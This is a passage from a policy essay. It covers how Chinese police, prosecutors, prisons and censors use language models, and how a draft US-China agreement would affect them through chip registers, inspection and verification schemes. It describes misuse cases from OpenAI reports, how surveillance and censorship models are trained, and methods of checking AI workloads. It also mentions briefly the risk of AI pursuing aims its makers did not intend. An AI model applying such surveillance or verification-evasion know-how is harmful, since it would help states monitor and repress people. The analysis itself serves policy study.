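| Hangzhou city platform, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Processing city data | Integration announced |
| Weiyuan county police, Gansu, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Analysing the movements of suspects and vehicles, deploying officers | Integration announced |
| Shanghai prosecutors, 2023 to March 2025 | Their own model, a second one, then DeepSeek | Reviewing evidence, recommending sentences | Working system |
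| Anhui prosecutors, April 2025 | iFlyTek | Theft, injury, traffic and dangerous-driving cases | Launched across the province |
| Shenzhen courts, 2024 | Not named | Drafting judgments and other documents | Civil and commercial cases only |
| Fujian prisons, March 2025 | DeepSeek | Profiling prisoners and predicting their behaviour | Under construction |
| Drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan | DeepSeek | Individual treatment plans, warnings of emotional changes | In use, according to the centre |

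The police entries are the weakest. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Hangzhou and Weiyuan announced the next month that they had integrated DeepSeek's technology. A technician can connect a downloaded model to an existing search screen in days, but cleaning up the records behind it takes years. Some of these announcements probably reflect local officials' wish to be associated with a national success more than they reflect daily police work. Ryan and colleagues themselves say generative AI in city platforms is at a relatively early stage, and Pudong, whose platform is among the best known, had not announced any use of language models when they wrote.

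In 2023 the Shanghai procuratorate, the office that prosecutes crimes in the city, began training models on more than 200,000 legal documents. The resulting system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. Prosecutors must explain their reasons and get a superior's approval if they want to drop a case the model recommends prosecuting, or if they prefer probation where it recommends prison. Face recognition never gave the leadership this kind of check on prosecutors. A government that has long had trouble knowing what its local officials are doing might value that more than another tool for watching the public.

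Officials in Anhui report that iFlyTek's system has cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent. These officials are responsible for the system, and their figure covers common offences with fairly standard paperwork. The saving may not be as large in complicated fraud cases, and in political cases the speed of review seldom affects the outcome.

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told every Chinese court to develop a competent AI system by 2025, while insisting that AI would only assist judges and never decide cases. Shenzhen's system covers 85 steps from filing to judgment. The judge confirms the key facts, and the system drafts the document. By October 2024 iFlyTek had installed its Spark language model in 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts. Those 28 were under one per cent of China's roughly 3,500 courts, although other companies also supply the courts.

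Prisons make more ambitious claims. Fujian's prison administration wants to use prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments to build a "knowledge graph", a database of people and their connections, with DeepSeek's help. It hopes to predict how each prisoner will develop. Much of the other equipment in Chinese "smart prisons" does not use language models. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face recognition roll call flags prisoners who look angry so that a psychologist can see them, and in 2019 Yancheng Prison had a system for tracking inmates around the clock.

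### Censorship

General-purpose models are most clearly in daily use in online censorship. Baidu's two moderation products both run on its Ernie family of models. When human reviewers settle a doubtful case, their decision is used in further training. Customers can rent the service or install it on their own machines. Smaller companies compete for the same business. One of them, Eefung in Changsha, sells governments and companies a set of monitoring tools called Eagle Eye and says that its report-writing system makes an analyst more than ten times as efficient. It is well established that these products exist and have customers, but the claims about how well they work come mostly from the sellers.

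A leaked dataset suggests how such a model might be trained. In March 2025 the American technology news site TechCrunch reported on 133,000 texts left on an unprotected server, found by the same researcher who found the Zhangjiakou police dashboard. The accompanying instructions directed a language model to look for sensitive material about politics, society and the armed forces, with top priority for subjects such as pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes. One text used the old saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which can refer to a powerful man's fall without naming him. The newest entries dated from December 2024. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the collection, so although it is good evidence that someone was developing a censor of this kind, it does not show that one went into service.

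Language models can judge pictures too. Fergus Ryan, the lead author of the Australian study, described one test in *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a March 2026 interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS. He recalled that a model from Alibaba, given a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang, described "individuals in a public setting holding signs with incorrect statements". To write this, the model had to read the signs and connect them with the official position. A censor needs this skill, and older image filters, which looked for known faces, flags or pictures, lacked it.

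Even so, companies keep hiring people. In job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected in 2025, companies ask reviewers to report the software's mistakes and pick up new slang, so that engineers can improve it. Most of the advertisements offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At the middle of that range, a platform with a thousand reviewers would pay them 54 million yuan a year, less than $8 million. Replacing all of them with a better model would save a company the size of ByteDance very little. The Party might still value such a model highly, because an uncensored post can spread widely in the minutes before a reviewer sees it.

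### Languages that the models handle badly

A law on ethnic unity gives the Chinese state an obvious reason to want better models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and other minority languages. The law, in force since mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to give their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It also requires offending content to be deleted and reported, and requires local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic tension. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that a law this broad needs so much labour that only AI could realistically supply it.

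Their essay, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguishes three jobs for AI: policing content, learning the languages from data the state provides, and producing both approved material and intelligence on people of interest. They think the law has arrived before AI can police content. The models they tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. They also found that the state was making progress with language data, but that it had not yet reached the commercial models people use.

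The hate speech test is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that writes abuse in Kazakh has poor safeguards in Kazakh, but it evidently knows some of the language, and a police force could use that knowledge to search for forbidden posts. The state's spending is better evidence of the weakness. Ryan and colleagues explain that commercial developers have little reason to serve such small groups of customers, and that public money fills the gap. Since 2023 a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing has been developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its aims is a platform that would find and follow online discussion topics, measure the mood and give early warnings.

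Some of this work has moved beyond research. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto servers with Huawei's AI chips. Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reported that a Tibetan model announced that November still had to go through official registration. In the border city of Khorgos, DeepSeek launched a government service platform in 2025 that answers in Uyghur and Kazakh as well as Chinese and Russian. Detecting dissent in a joke is harder than answering questions about permits, and the monitoring platform at Minzu University is still a research goal.

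Text is scarcer than computing power for this work, which reduces the effect of a ban. If the laboratory gathered ten billion tokens of Uyghur and Tibetan, training DeepSeek-R1 on all of them would take less than a quarter of the computation that requires inspectors' approval. But the quality of the underlying model matters most where text is scarce, because a strong model applies much of what it has learned from Chinese and English and needs fewer examples of Tibetan. A ban would freeze the general models and so slow progress in the languages that the police are least able to read.

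### Sales pitches, proposals and patents

Evidence about the next generation of tools comes largely from people who want to sell them. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has published several accounts of Chinese users it banned. The first, *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), describes a group that used ChatGPT to write sales material for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the sales material, the tool searched foreign social media for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed the results to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, or whether anyone ever put the tool into service.

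OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more proposals. One user wanted help planning a social media "probe" that would look for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of people on their way. ChatGPT helped write the documents but did none of the monitoring. The Uyghur proposal in particular needs little AI, since police databases under the Golden Shield programme were already raising alarms over train and flight bookings in the 2000s.

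OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case closer to actual operations, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, mainly Chinese, run on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's investigators found online activity consistent with some of these tactics. ChatGPT refused when the same user asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

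OpenAI sees only its own users, who are unlikely to be typical of Chinese police, and it has a commercial interest in presenting American AI as the democratic alternative. Still, it is careful about what it cannot confirm, and its reports show that people close to the security services think language models are worth having.

Frontline police officers are in short supply, and vendors at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in early June 2026 promised to save labour. Albee Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, describes a camera from the Tianjin company Tiandy that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people who stand in front of it for about ten seconds. Tiandy said the results were more than 90 per cent accurate and recommended four cameras for a room where two dozen people wait for interrogation.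 Its system can also report officers who break the rules, for example by leaving a detainee alone. Some exhibitors advertised analysis with language models, but the camera is narrow AI, so companies could freely train its successors under a ban.

Police researchers are building tools for themselves as well. Zhang Tong (2026), in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*, reports that a team with links to law enforcement collected material from hidden Chinese-language sites and developed AI tools to classify it. Published research is a stage beyond a sales pitch, but a journal article does not show that detectives use the tools.

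Patents are even further from daily use. AsiaNews, summarising work by Alex Colville of the China Media Project, describes a patent from the Fujian Police Academy, published in December 2025, for a system that would spot "potential mass incidents", the official phrase for protests, strikes and riots. The system would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports, and would review the recordings after missing an incident so that it could improve. A university in Chongqing has designed a system for government offices that would look for strong emotion in the faces and voices of petitioners, people who take their complaints to higher authorities. Huawei has patented a method for working out where a grid worker took a photograph. Some of the designs treat long unemployment, homelessness or staying at home for more than seven days as signs of danger.

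It is unclear how many of these systems anyone will build. Inventors at Chinese universities and companies file patents for many reasons, including promotion and subsidies. Detecting a crowd or a shout also does not require a language model. Still, the patents show that the inventors expect officials to want warning of a protest before it starts.

### What better models would add

Nearly all the systems described so far stop when a person has to act. The model writes a summary for an officer to read, or flags a post for a reviewer to decide on. The most valuable ability a better model could add is continuing the work from there.

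In the case of the unpaid workers, an agent might check each morning for new complaints about the developer, ask the grid worker whether the men are still on site, request footage from the nearest camera, and alert the police only if a crowd seemed likely. It could do this for every wage dispute in the city at once. At present each step takes somebody's time. In Xinjiang the platform relied on mass home visits by officials, and few provinces had the resources to do the same. Local staff can also be lazy or corrupt, or side with their neighbours, and a state that relied on agents would need fewer people to cooperate.

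Some police forces are already planning in this direction. The police in Wuxi, near Shanghai, have a squad of robots and more than twenty kinds of robotic dog, developed with eight local AI companies. *AI-empowered safety* reports that robots there already direct traffic and answer questions about household registration. The police next plan to have robots patrol residential areas on their own and report incidents to the command centre, where officers could look through the robots' cameras. The robots would follow set routes and leave the response to people.

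Agents need better models mainly to become more reliable. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If any mistake spoils the result, it completes 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, of its tasks correctly. At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to 82 per cent. A small improvement in the model can therefore turn an agent that officers have to supervise constantly into one they can mostly leave alone. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the true figures would be higher, but small gains at each step would still add up over a long task.

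Predicting protests presents a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of ten million are about to join a protest. A system that identifies 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, produces 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, more than any police force could follow up. If a better model wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, there would be about 1,000 false alerts, and officers could visit everyone on the list. It is doubtful that any model could be this accurate, since many protests begin with an accident or an insult that nobody foresaw. But even a fair chance of predicting protests would be reason enough for Beijing to keep open the option of building such a model.

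Better models would also need fewer human reviewers to catch satire and coded speech. Ryan and colleagues expect future advances to remove much of the remaining dependence on people. But users invent new codes once the old ones stop working, so a frozen model would gradually miss more current slang and references to recent events unless its owners kept training it.

### How much released models can already do

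The counterargument is that the state hardly needs new models for these tasks. When OpenAI examined the code for the protest-monitoring tool in its 2025 account, the model named most often was Llama 3.1 8B, a small system that Meta gives away and that runs on a good home computer. If that model was good enough for the tool's makers, they did not need the best systems of 2026. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the Strict Threshold and far less than the computation used to train DeepSeek's models.

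The Shanghai prosecutors probably did only a modest amount of training too. If their 200,000 documents averaged 5,000 tokens each, they contained a billion tokens in total, and further training on that much text would stay far below the level at which the draft agreement requires an inspector's approval. Censors could use the same method to teach a model new slang every month. ChatGPT's refusal to help with the operation against Japan's prime minister seems to have changed little, because the operators had other means.

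Any freeze would also start from the models that exist when it takes effect. The deployments of 2025 mostly used DeepSeek's models of that year, and Chinese developers have since released much stronger ones. Police forces that are still connecting R1 to their records could switch to these without anyone training a new model. Since most city platforms had barely begun to use language models by the end of 2025, Beijing could expect years of improvement from wider use alone.

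There is also little evidence that agencies depend on these tools in the strict sense of no longer being able to do their work without them. There are no reports of a police force dismissing its analysts because of DeepSeek, and the platforms are still advertising for censors. If every language model in the Chinese state stopped working, prosecutors would read their files more slowly and more forbidden posts would stay up for longer, but the state would still have its cameras, blacklists and grid workers. A ban mainly threatens future gains. Leaders can care about those a great deal, particularly if they have built a national plan around them, but that is a weaker motive than the fear of losing something they already need.

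The reply does not resolve the concern about agents. Released models can perform each step of the wage dispute, but nobody has shown that they can run thousands of such cases for months with little supervision, so a freeze might lose the state something that careful engineering could not fully replace. The reply also does not adequately account for the computing power required. Suppose a model with seven billion parameters converts each picture into 1,000 tokens. Describing one picture then takes 2 × 7 billion × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10^13 operations, and an H100 chip running at 30 per cent of its top speed could manage about 21 pictures a second. Describing one picture a minute from each of the 290,000 cameras in Pudong would take about 230 such chips, and doing the same for the country's 200 million cameras would take more than 150,000.

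Engineers could cut these numbers sharply by using a simple motion detector to choose which pictures to describe. Without a ban, they could also expect smaller models to become as good as today's larger ones, so the same chips would cover more cameras. Under the draft agreement, developers would need approval to train a model even on the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, and an American inspector could refuse it. Even 230 of these chips in one place is more than fourteen times the limit above which an owner has to declare a cluster and accept monitoring. The owner in this case would be a district government that shares its video with the police.

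## The view that foreign inspection, more than lost capability, would deter Beijing

A district government that declared its AI chips under MIRI's draft would also have to let foreigners check what those chips do. Beijing may find that harder to accept than a freeze on new models. It could keep running its present software, but some of the computers involved would appear on a list held by the United States, and the police would have to account for the work those computers had done. A security service that depends on secrecy might well prefer weaker software to foreign inspection.

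Hardly anyone has made this argument about Chinese police computers specifically. It draws on the draft's rules on chips and on research into verification, the methods each side would use to check that the other keeps its word. Scher and colleagues partly concede the point, since they expect intelligence agencies and armed forces "may not want any monitoring of their data centers". The people most likely to object would probably also have a say. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society essay on the AI talks that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, lists the ministries of state security and public security among the Chinese bodies with a stake in the talks. Asia Society also considers the talks vulnerable to worries about access, verification and security.

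### What China would have to declare

The draft's rules apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in one place, have fast links or work together on the same tasks. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to find all its clusters and gather them at declared sites. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Countries would need to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval to move a chip. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

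Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger, monitored centres, though their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely. The draft's appendix allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120 days in the main text. Many police systems are probably that small, so the difference matters to the police.

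Huawei's Ascend 910B, a common Chinese AI chip, performs about 320 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, though versions differ. An H100 performs 990 trillion, so one Ascend counts as 0.32 of an H100, and 50 Ascends make a covered cluster. At eight chips per server, that is just over six servers.

A police force can run a good language model on much less. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Ascend 910B usually has 64 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold the model with some memory left over for running it. The two servers amount to about 5 H100-equivalents, a third of the limit. A county force like Weiyuan's could therefore give its officers DeepSeek without declaring anything.

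Face recognition needs more computing power as a city adds cameras, because the cameras film continuously. Outside reports on police tenders mostly give numbers of cameras and lists of functions, so the number of chips has to be estimated. Suppose a central computer examines five frames a second from each camera, uses 100 billion operations to find the faces in each frame, and uses another 24 billion to convert one new face a second into numbers. Each camera then needs 5 × 100 billion + 24 billion, or 524 billion, operations a second. If the chips run at 30 per cent of their top speed, one H100 can serve about 570 cameras, and the limit for a covered cluster corresponds to roughly 9,000 cameras. The table applies this estimate to some known camera totals.

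| Cameras, if one computer analysed them all | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910B chips | Covered cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chongxin county's 2019 request: 400 | 0.7 | 3 | No |
| Video channels Pudong shared with police in 2019: 8,000 | 14 | 44 | No, but close |
| Pingyi county, 2016: 28,500 | 50 | 156 | Yes |
| Pudong district, 2021: 290,000 | 510 | 1,600 | Yes |

None of these places is known to analyse every camera's footage this way, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the systems analysed one frame a second, the limit would rise to about 38,000 cameras, and Pingyi would fall below it. Still, the estimate suggests that most counties would have little to declare, while large cities and provincial police forces would have to register their systems. Even a system for all of Pudong's cameras would be too small to stay where it was, unless its chips were already in a large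 data centre.

### The chips inside cameras

On a literal reading, the small AI processors in many cameras would also count towards a cluster. To compare chips that work at different precisions, the draft multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. A camera processor that performs 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 32, so about 7,900 such cameras would equal 16 H100s.

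Whether a city's street cameras form a cluster depends on how they are connected. Machines count as networked if the links between them total more than 25 gigabits a second, and 8,000 cameras each sending video at 4 megabits a second reach 32 gigabits. The cameras also arguably work together when they follow one suspect across town. If they counted as a cluster, China would have to put them inside declared data centres, and the register would list the position of every camera.

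The drafters cannot have meant this, because the same wording would cover the phones on a mobile network, and their commentary on loose chips is about sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Setting a minimum speed for each chip in the planned annex would solve the problem. Chinese negotiators would surely ask for one, and Washington would have no obvious reason to refuse. Cities that run face recognition inside the camera would then need far fewer central chips than the table shows.

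### What inspectors could learn

The draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites. Inspectors could be there in person, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators might have to declare the jobs their chips perform, and the technical body could have some of those jobs rerun to check the declarations.

Even a centre's power readings might show an American analyst what worries the authorities and how quickly the police react, for example if consumption rose every year before the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or within an hour of a factory closure.

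Rerunning a job could reveal much more. To repeat a model's summary of complaints about unpaid wages, somebody has to give the model the same complaints, including names and telephone numbers. Other jobs could contain the hotel, telephone and bank records that police platforms hold. NetAskari recalls that police managed to trace the people journalists had spoken to on reporting trips to sensitive regions. A sample of real police queries might identify informants or show which officials the Party is watching.

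Beijing would probably worry even more about inspectors learning its surveillance methods than about them learning its targets. The cameras and travel records that help police find a protester also help the Ministry of State Security find foreign spies. If American inspectors learned which patterns the software detects and which it misses, the CIA could use that knowledge to protect its agents in China. This risk is the best reason to think that inspection would matter more to Beijing than slower progress in language models, and it applies even to officials who care little about what foreigners think of Chinese policing.

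The draft makes this fear worse by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to both the United States and China, unfiltered. Inspectors on special visits to suspected sites must keep unrelated secrets to themselves, but that rule doesn't cover what reaches the technical body, so a police secret is safe only if inspectors never obtain it. Washington would learn a good deal from the register alone. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and serial numbers could help American investigators trace who sold them.

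The United States and China could also interview researchers whose work comes close to restricted AI research, and place auditors in selected organisations. Whistleblowers who reported violations, such as concealed chips, would be guaranteed asylum abroad for themselves and their families, and any confidentiality agreement that barred such reports would be void. These protections would not cover someone who only wanted to report repression. But they would give an engineer in a police data centre a lawful way to contact a foreign government, which China's counter-intelligence officers would not welcome.

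### Control over the machines

Beijing would also lose some control over its computers. Whenever the technical body could not be sure that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. China's veto should prevent Washington from using these devices on its own, but the Chinese police would still rely on machines with a foreign-approved off-switch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and found that the main objection to remote shut-off was political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

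Leaving the agreement would also mean losing computing capacity. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, either send its covered clusters to a place the Executive Council approved or make them permanently unusable. If Beijing withdrew, a city that had moved its video analysis to a declared centre would lose that analysis. Its cameras would still record, but officers would have to watch the footage themselves.

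The rules on production would affect the police more slowly. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual world production at a level that allows for replacement and modest growth. The draft also bans the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so police who wanted more computing power would need more chips of the present kind.

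The police would need about 460,000 Ascend 910Bs for a language model to describe one picture a minute from each of the country's 200 million cameras. If a chip lasts five years, they would need more than 90,000 replacements a year, and factories, hospitals and the army would want chips from the same limited supply. Beijing could veto a supply limit it thought too low, but it would find it harder to escape the ban on better chip designs, which is part of the draft from the start and would hold back an industry it has spent years building up. That loss of future capability would count against the agreement even if no inspector ever entered a police building.

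### How the draft could protect police secrets

Inspectors would never examine much of what the police most want to hide, because hotel registers, blacklists and case files can sit on ordinary servers, which the draft does not cover. The draft also calls for countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. The Xinjiang platform ran largely on simple rules when Human Rights Watch examined it, and such rules need no AI chips. Inspectors would have reason to look only at the data going into an AI chip and the answer coming out.

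Under Article VII of the draft, sensitive facilities may also have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security for the inspectors who do enter. Police data centres could plausibly qualify, since the test includes national security. The drafters admit that treating sites differently might look unfair, and they do not say how little access would still be enough.

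For the few police models large enough to need approval for training, inspectors could review the training data on-site. They could not copy it or remove any storage device, and the system would log what they opened, but they could still remember names they had seen. Software could do some of the reading instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running programs that detect AI-written text over the training data, to check compliance with any rules on using such text. Most training of police models falls below the level that needs approval, so the daily running of models is the larger problem.

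Remote use is a weaker protection. Scher and colleagues don't consider it a great burden, because companies already rent computers they never see. But the police would have to send live video to a building where foreign inspectors work. Beijing could reduce the risk by gathering police chips in a few of its own police-guarded centres. That might suit the Ministry of Public Security, which has spent two decades trying to make local forces share their data.

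How much inspectors need to see depends on what they are looking for. Under the draft, they mainly want to know whether chips are training a large new model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If the police used only slow cables between their servers, inspectors could check the cables without reading the files. But Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI itself, describes general measures of this kind as insufficient and calls for evidence of every separate job. If governments also decided that the strongest existing models were dangerous to use, inspectors would need to know what people were asking those models to do, which would make the secrecy objection far more serious.

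Arms control gives some reason to think Beijing might accept foreign inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union, whose security services were about as secretive as China's are now, let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant for years. The inspectors could weigh vehicles on their way out and X-ray some of them, but had no right to look around inside. Unlike a missile plant, though, a data centre can hold files on millions of citizens, and inspectors would learn less about what it produces by watching its gates.

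### Checking without seeing the data

Researchers are trying to remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, explains that one side can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other side the result, with proof that it used the right program and data, without revealing the data.

Cankaya's design shows how this might work in a police data centre. An officer asks a language model to summarise a complaint, and the request travels to the AI chips through a fibre-optic cable. A device on the cable computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that changes completely if the data change at all. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. Only the hash leaves the building, and the police keep the original request. They also receive a copy of the outgoing signal, so they can check that it contains nothing else.

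Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The police bring the matching originals into a sealed computing room on police premises, where each side's computers confirm that the originals produce those hashes, then rerun the job to see whether it gives the same answer. The American inspectors never read the complaint, but if the computers agree that it does, the inspectors receive a short verdict, for instance that the chips ran an approved model and did no training.

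Inspectors would need to sample few records to detect false ones. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of including at least one false record, however many records there are. In a centre that handled a million queries a day, 3,200 would be about 0.3 per cent of one day's queries.

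The method fits language models better than cameras. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for data centres that answer customers' written requests, and the owner must be able to produce the original data for as long as the agreement requires. For 8,000 cameras recording at 4 megabits a second each, the original data would be about 350 terabytes of video a day. The police keep some footage anyway, but probably not for years. They would also have to preserve a full record of their queries, which inspectors could later examine with better software. A security service might object to keeping that record even if nobody abroad could read it.

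Another approach relies on processors that contain an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to see. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing reports. Before an enclave receives any data, it sends each party a signed report with hashes of all the software it has loaded. Each party compares these with the hashes of the software it expects, so neither has to trust the other. But both must trust the manufacturer, and Beijing would have as little reason to rely on Nvidia's signature as Washington would to rely on Huawei's.

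Cankaya therefore advises against looking for a chip that both countries would trust. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts its own computers. The two sides share only simple optical components, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, and both can examine these components under a microscope.

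### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated physical inspection as the only verification method that governments could use immediately. Enclaves secure enough for a treaty, and meters inside chips that count their operations, still needed research. Ansari cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Scher and colleagues similarly expect secure remote monitoring of chips to take two to five years to develop, plus the time to install it.

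Companies already sell some of this technology for other purposes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, found several firms that run AI models inside enclaves for paying customers. It also found that makers had accepted weaker protection against physical attack in return for speed. That may be fine for a cloud company's customers, but an agreement between rival governments needs stronger protection. Nvidia has documented this feature for its H100 and B200 chips, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI suppliers it examined offered it through the interfaces their customers use.

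Devices outside the chip may be ready sooner. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their network device in a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (mid-2026) describes a pilot that used network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, though Amodo builds this hardware and so has an interest in sounding hopeful. Its sensors for electrical current also provided the measurements for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). That study tests whether the electricity a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared, which can be checked without reading any files. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods like those in Amodo's pilot on H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them.

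*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Some Chinese experts accept the general idea. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes that checks should be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and that they need not expose a model's weights or data. However, Dong is writing about tests of advanced models and does not discuss police computers. All the tests described here used American chips, so someone would have to repeat them on Huawei's before a Chinese ministry could judge what they would reveal.

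If an agreement began before this technology was ready, the chips would have to stay switched off unless inspectors were on-site. The secrecy problem would therefore be worst for the police in the first few years, when neither side had much experience of the other's behaviour.

### American agencies would face the same exposure

The draft treats both powers alike. China would receive the American register, including any covered clusters that intelligence agencies and the armed forces own. The technical body would send both countries the same unfiltered reports. Chinese inspectors would be present in American data centres and could refuse large training runs there. An American engineer could seek asylum in China after reporting a violation. The National Security Agency would probably object to these terms as strongly as any Chinese ministry.

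That makes Beijing more likely to get the protections it wanted, since American negotiators would ask for them too. Both governments would want to hide their intelligence methods, but Beijing would also worry that details of how its police treat Uyghurs could lead to new sanctions on the companies that supply them. Each government would also have to accept from the other whatever secrecy it claimed for itself, so the more Beijing hid its police computers, the less its inspectors could find out about what the Americans were doing with theirs.

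## The view that a ban would serve the Communist Party's own security

Beijing might sign a ban to protect one-party rule, and tolerate American inspectors, if it thought that more advanced AI threatened the Party more than the inspectors did. The ban would stop a technology the leadership fears, while the police would keep the cameras, databases and language models they already have.

Hardly anyone has made this argument in full. Its parts come from Chinese security officials, who warn about AI without asking for a halt, and from Western writers who think AI may turn against the dictators who adopt it. Scher and colleagues allow for it by noting that people may support a halt without worrying about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The argument works only if the Party sees advanced AI as a danger to its rule, a ban would contain that danger, and rulers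 have nothing to gain from an AI they cannot be sure of controlling.

### The security ministry's warnings

The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police work, has been warning about AI for more than a year. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reported the ministry's public notice about fabricated news, stolen data and the incitement of "ideological confrontation". In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, described the risks in far more detail in an article for the internet regulator's magazine. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) counts six risks. Chen put political security first, ahead of cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technology controls, algorithmic decisions in social governance, and warfare.

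Chen's main political worry is that "hostile forces" can now produce rumours and divisive posts cheaply and in bulk. Cowhig, who translated the article, explains that this alarms a censoring state because the text is persuasive, varied, apparently human and cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale. Censors have long relied on software that finds and deletes copies of a post once they have identified it as forbidden. A language model can word the same accusation in ten thousand ways, and the censor has to judge the meaning of each one.

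These warnings show real fear, but mostly of what foreigners and dissidents might do with AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Chen sees the risks mainly as matters of political control, foreign threats and rivalry between states. His proposed remedies suggest that he does not favor a ban. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants a platform to monitor AI risks, faster legislation, and more research into computing chips and software. MIRI's draft would restrict much of that chip research. The China Daily article also calls AI a strategic industry, with security as the "baseline requirement" for developing it.

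Chen did not mention that American AI companies had called for a slower pace that same weekend. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing dismissed those calls. A day after the article appeared, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which names "loss of control" as a core risk. That is much closer to MIRI's concern, but the framework is non-binding guidance and deals mainly with software agents and robots.

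In April, Chen had ranked a broader set of threats to China in the Party journal Qiushi. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists them as foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a hegemonic power, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Chen counts losing that contest as a security threat, so he will not easily conclude that China should stop competing.

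### Political rules for chatbots

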